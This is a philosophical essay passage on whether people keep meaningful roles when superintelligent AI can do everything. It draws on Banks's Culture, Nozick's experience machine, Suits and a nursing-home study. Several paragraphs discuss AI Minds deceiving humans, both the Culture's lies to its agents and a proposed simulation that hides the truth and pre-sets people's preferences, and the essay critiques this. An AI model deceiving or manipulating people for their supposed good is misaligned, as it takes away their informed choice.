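Ziller asks the Hub what would happen if listeners didn't know that an AI had written the music. The Hub answers that the comparison would be unfair because somebody would be concealing information from them. In its case for human composers, the Hub assumes that everyone knows who did what, just as the climber knows about the aircraft and still carries on.

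A good test of a role is whether the person would still want it after learning the whole truth about it. The climber would, and the factory supervisor in Banks's essay probably would too. The Culture designed the factory to need a supervisor, but it does need one, and it would presumably run into trouble if he fell asleep. A crossword is still a puzzle even though someone left the squares blank on purpose. An agent who risks her life because she thinks a planet has no other hope would almost certainly feel betrayed if she learned that a Mind was looking on and could have saved it in an afternoon. Gurgeh and Zakalwe are also deceived, but the lies serve the mission rather than their need for purpose.

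One commenter on *Amputation of Destiny* proposes that superintelligences run simulated adventures in which everybody could be the hero, with the deception built in from the start. The villains would be actors or unconscious programs. The hero's companions would be real digital people who might not know that their world was a simulation, and the companions' makers would give them preferences that guaranteed they wouldn't resent it when they found out. This protects the companions from unhappiness only by deciding in advance what they will think of their treatment, which is no better than Daneel choosing a man who will say yes. The hero would also have saved nobody. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that most people would refuse to plug into a machine that could give them any experience they wanted, because they want to do things and not merely feel as if they had.

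Suits thought people might fool themselves. At the end of *The Grasshopper*, the hero imagines a utopia in which computers can do everything, and people build houses and solve scientific problems for the sake of the activity. Eventually they realise they are only playing games, and conclude that their lives are hardly worth living. So they persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than those built by computers, and finally pass laws against using the computers.

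There is some evidence that people can benefit from a job they know others could do for them. In 1976 the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin reported an experiment in an American nursing home. Residents on one floor heard a talk about their responsibility for their own lives, and each received a plant to look after. Residents on another floor heard that the staff were responsible for them, and the nurses watered their plants. Three weeks later, the first group was on average happier, more active and more alert. Only about ninety people took part, and the first group could also make other choices, such as which night to watch a film, so the difference can't be attributed to the plants alone. But the experiment didn't require residents to believe that the nurses were unable to water the plants.
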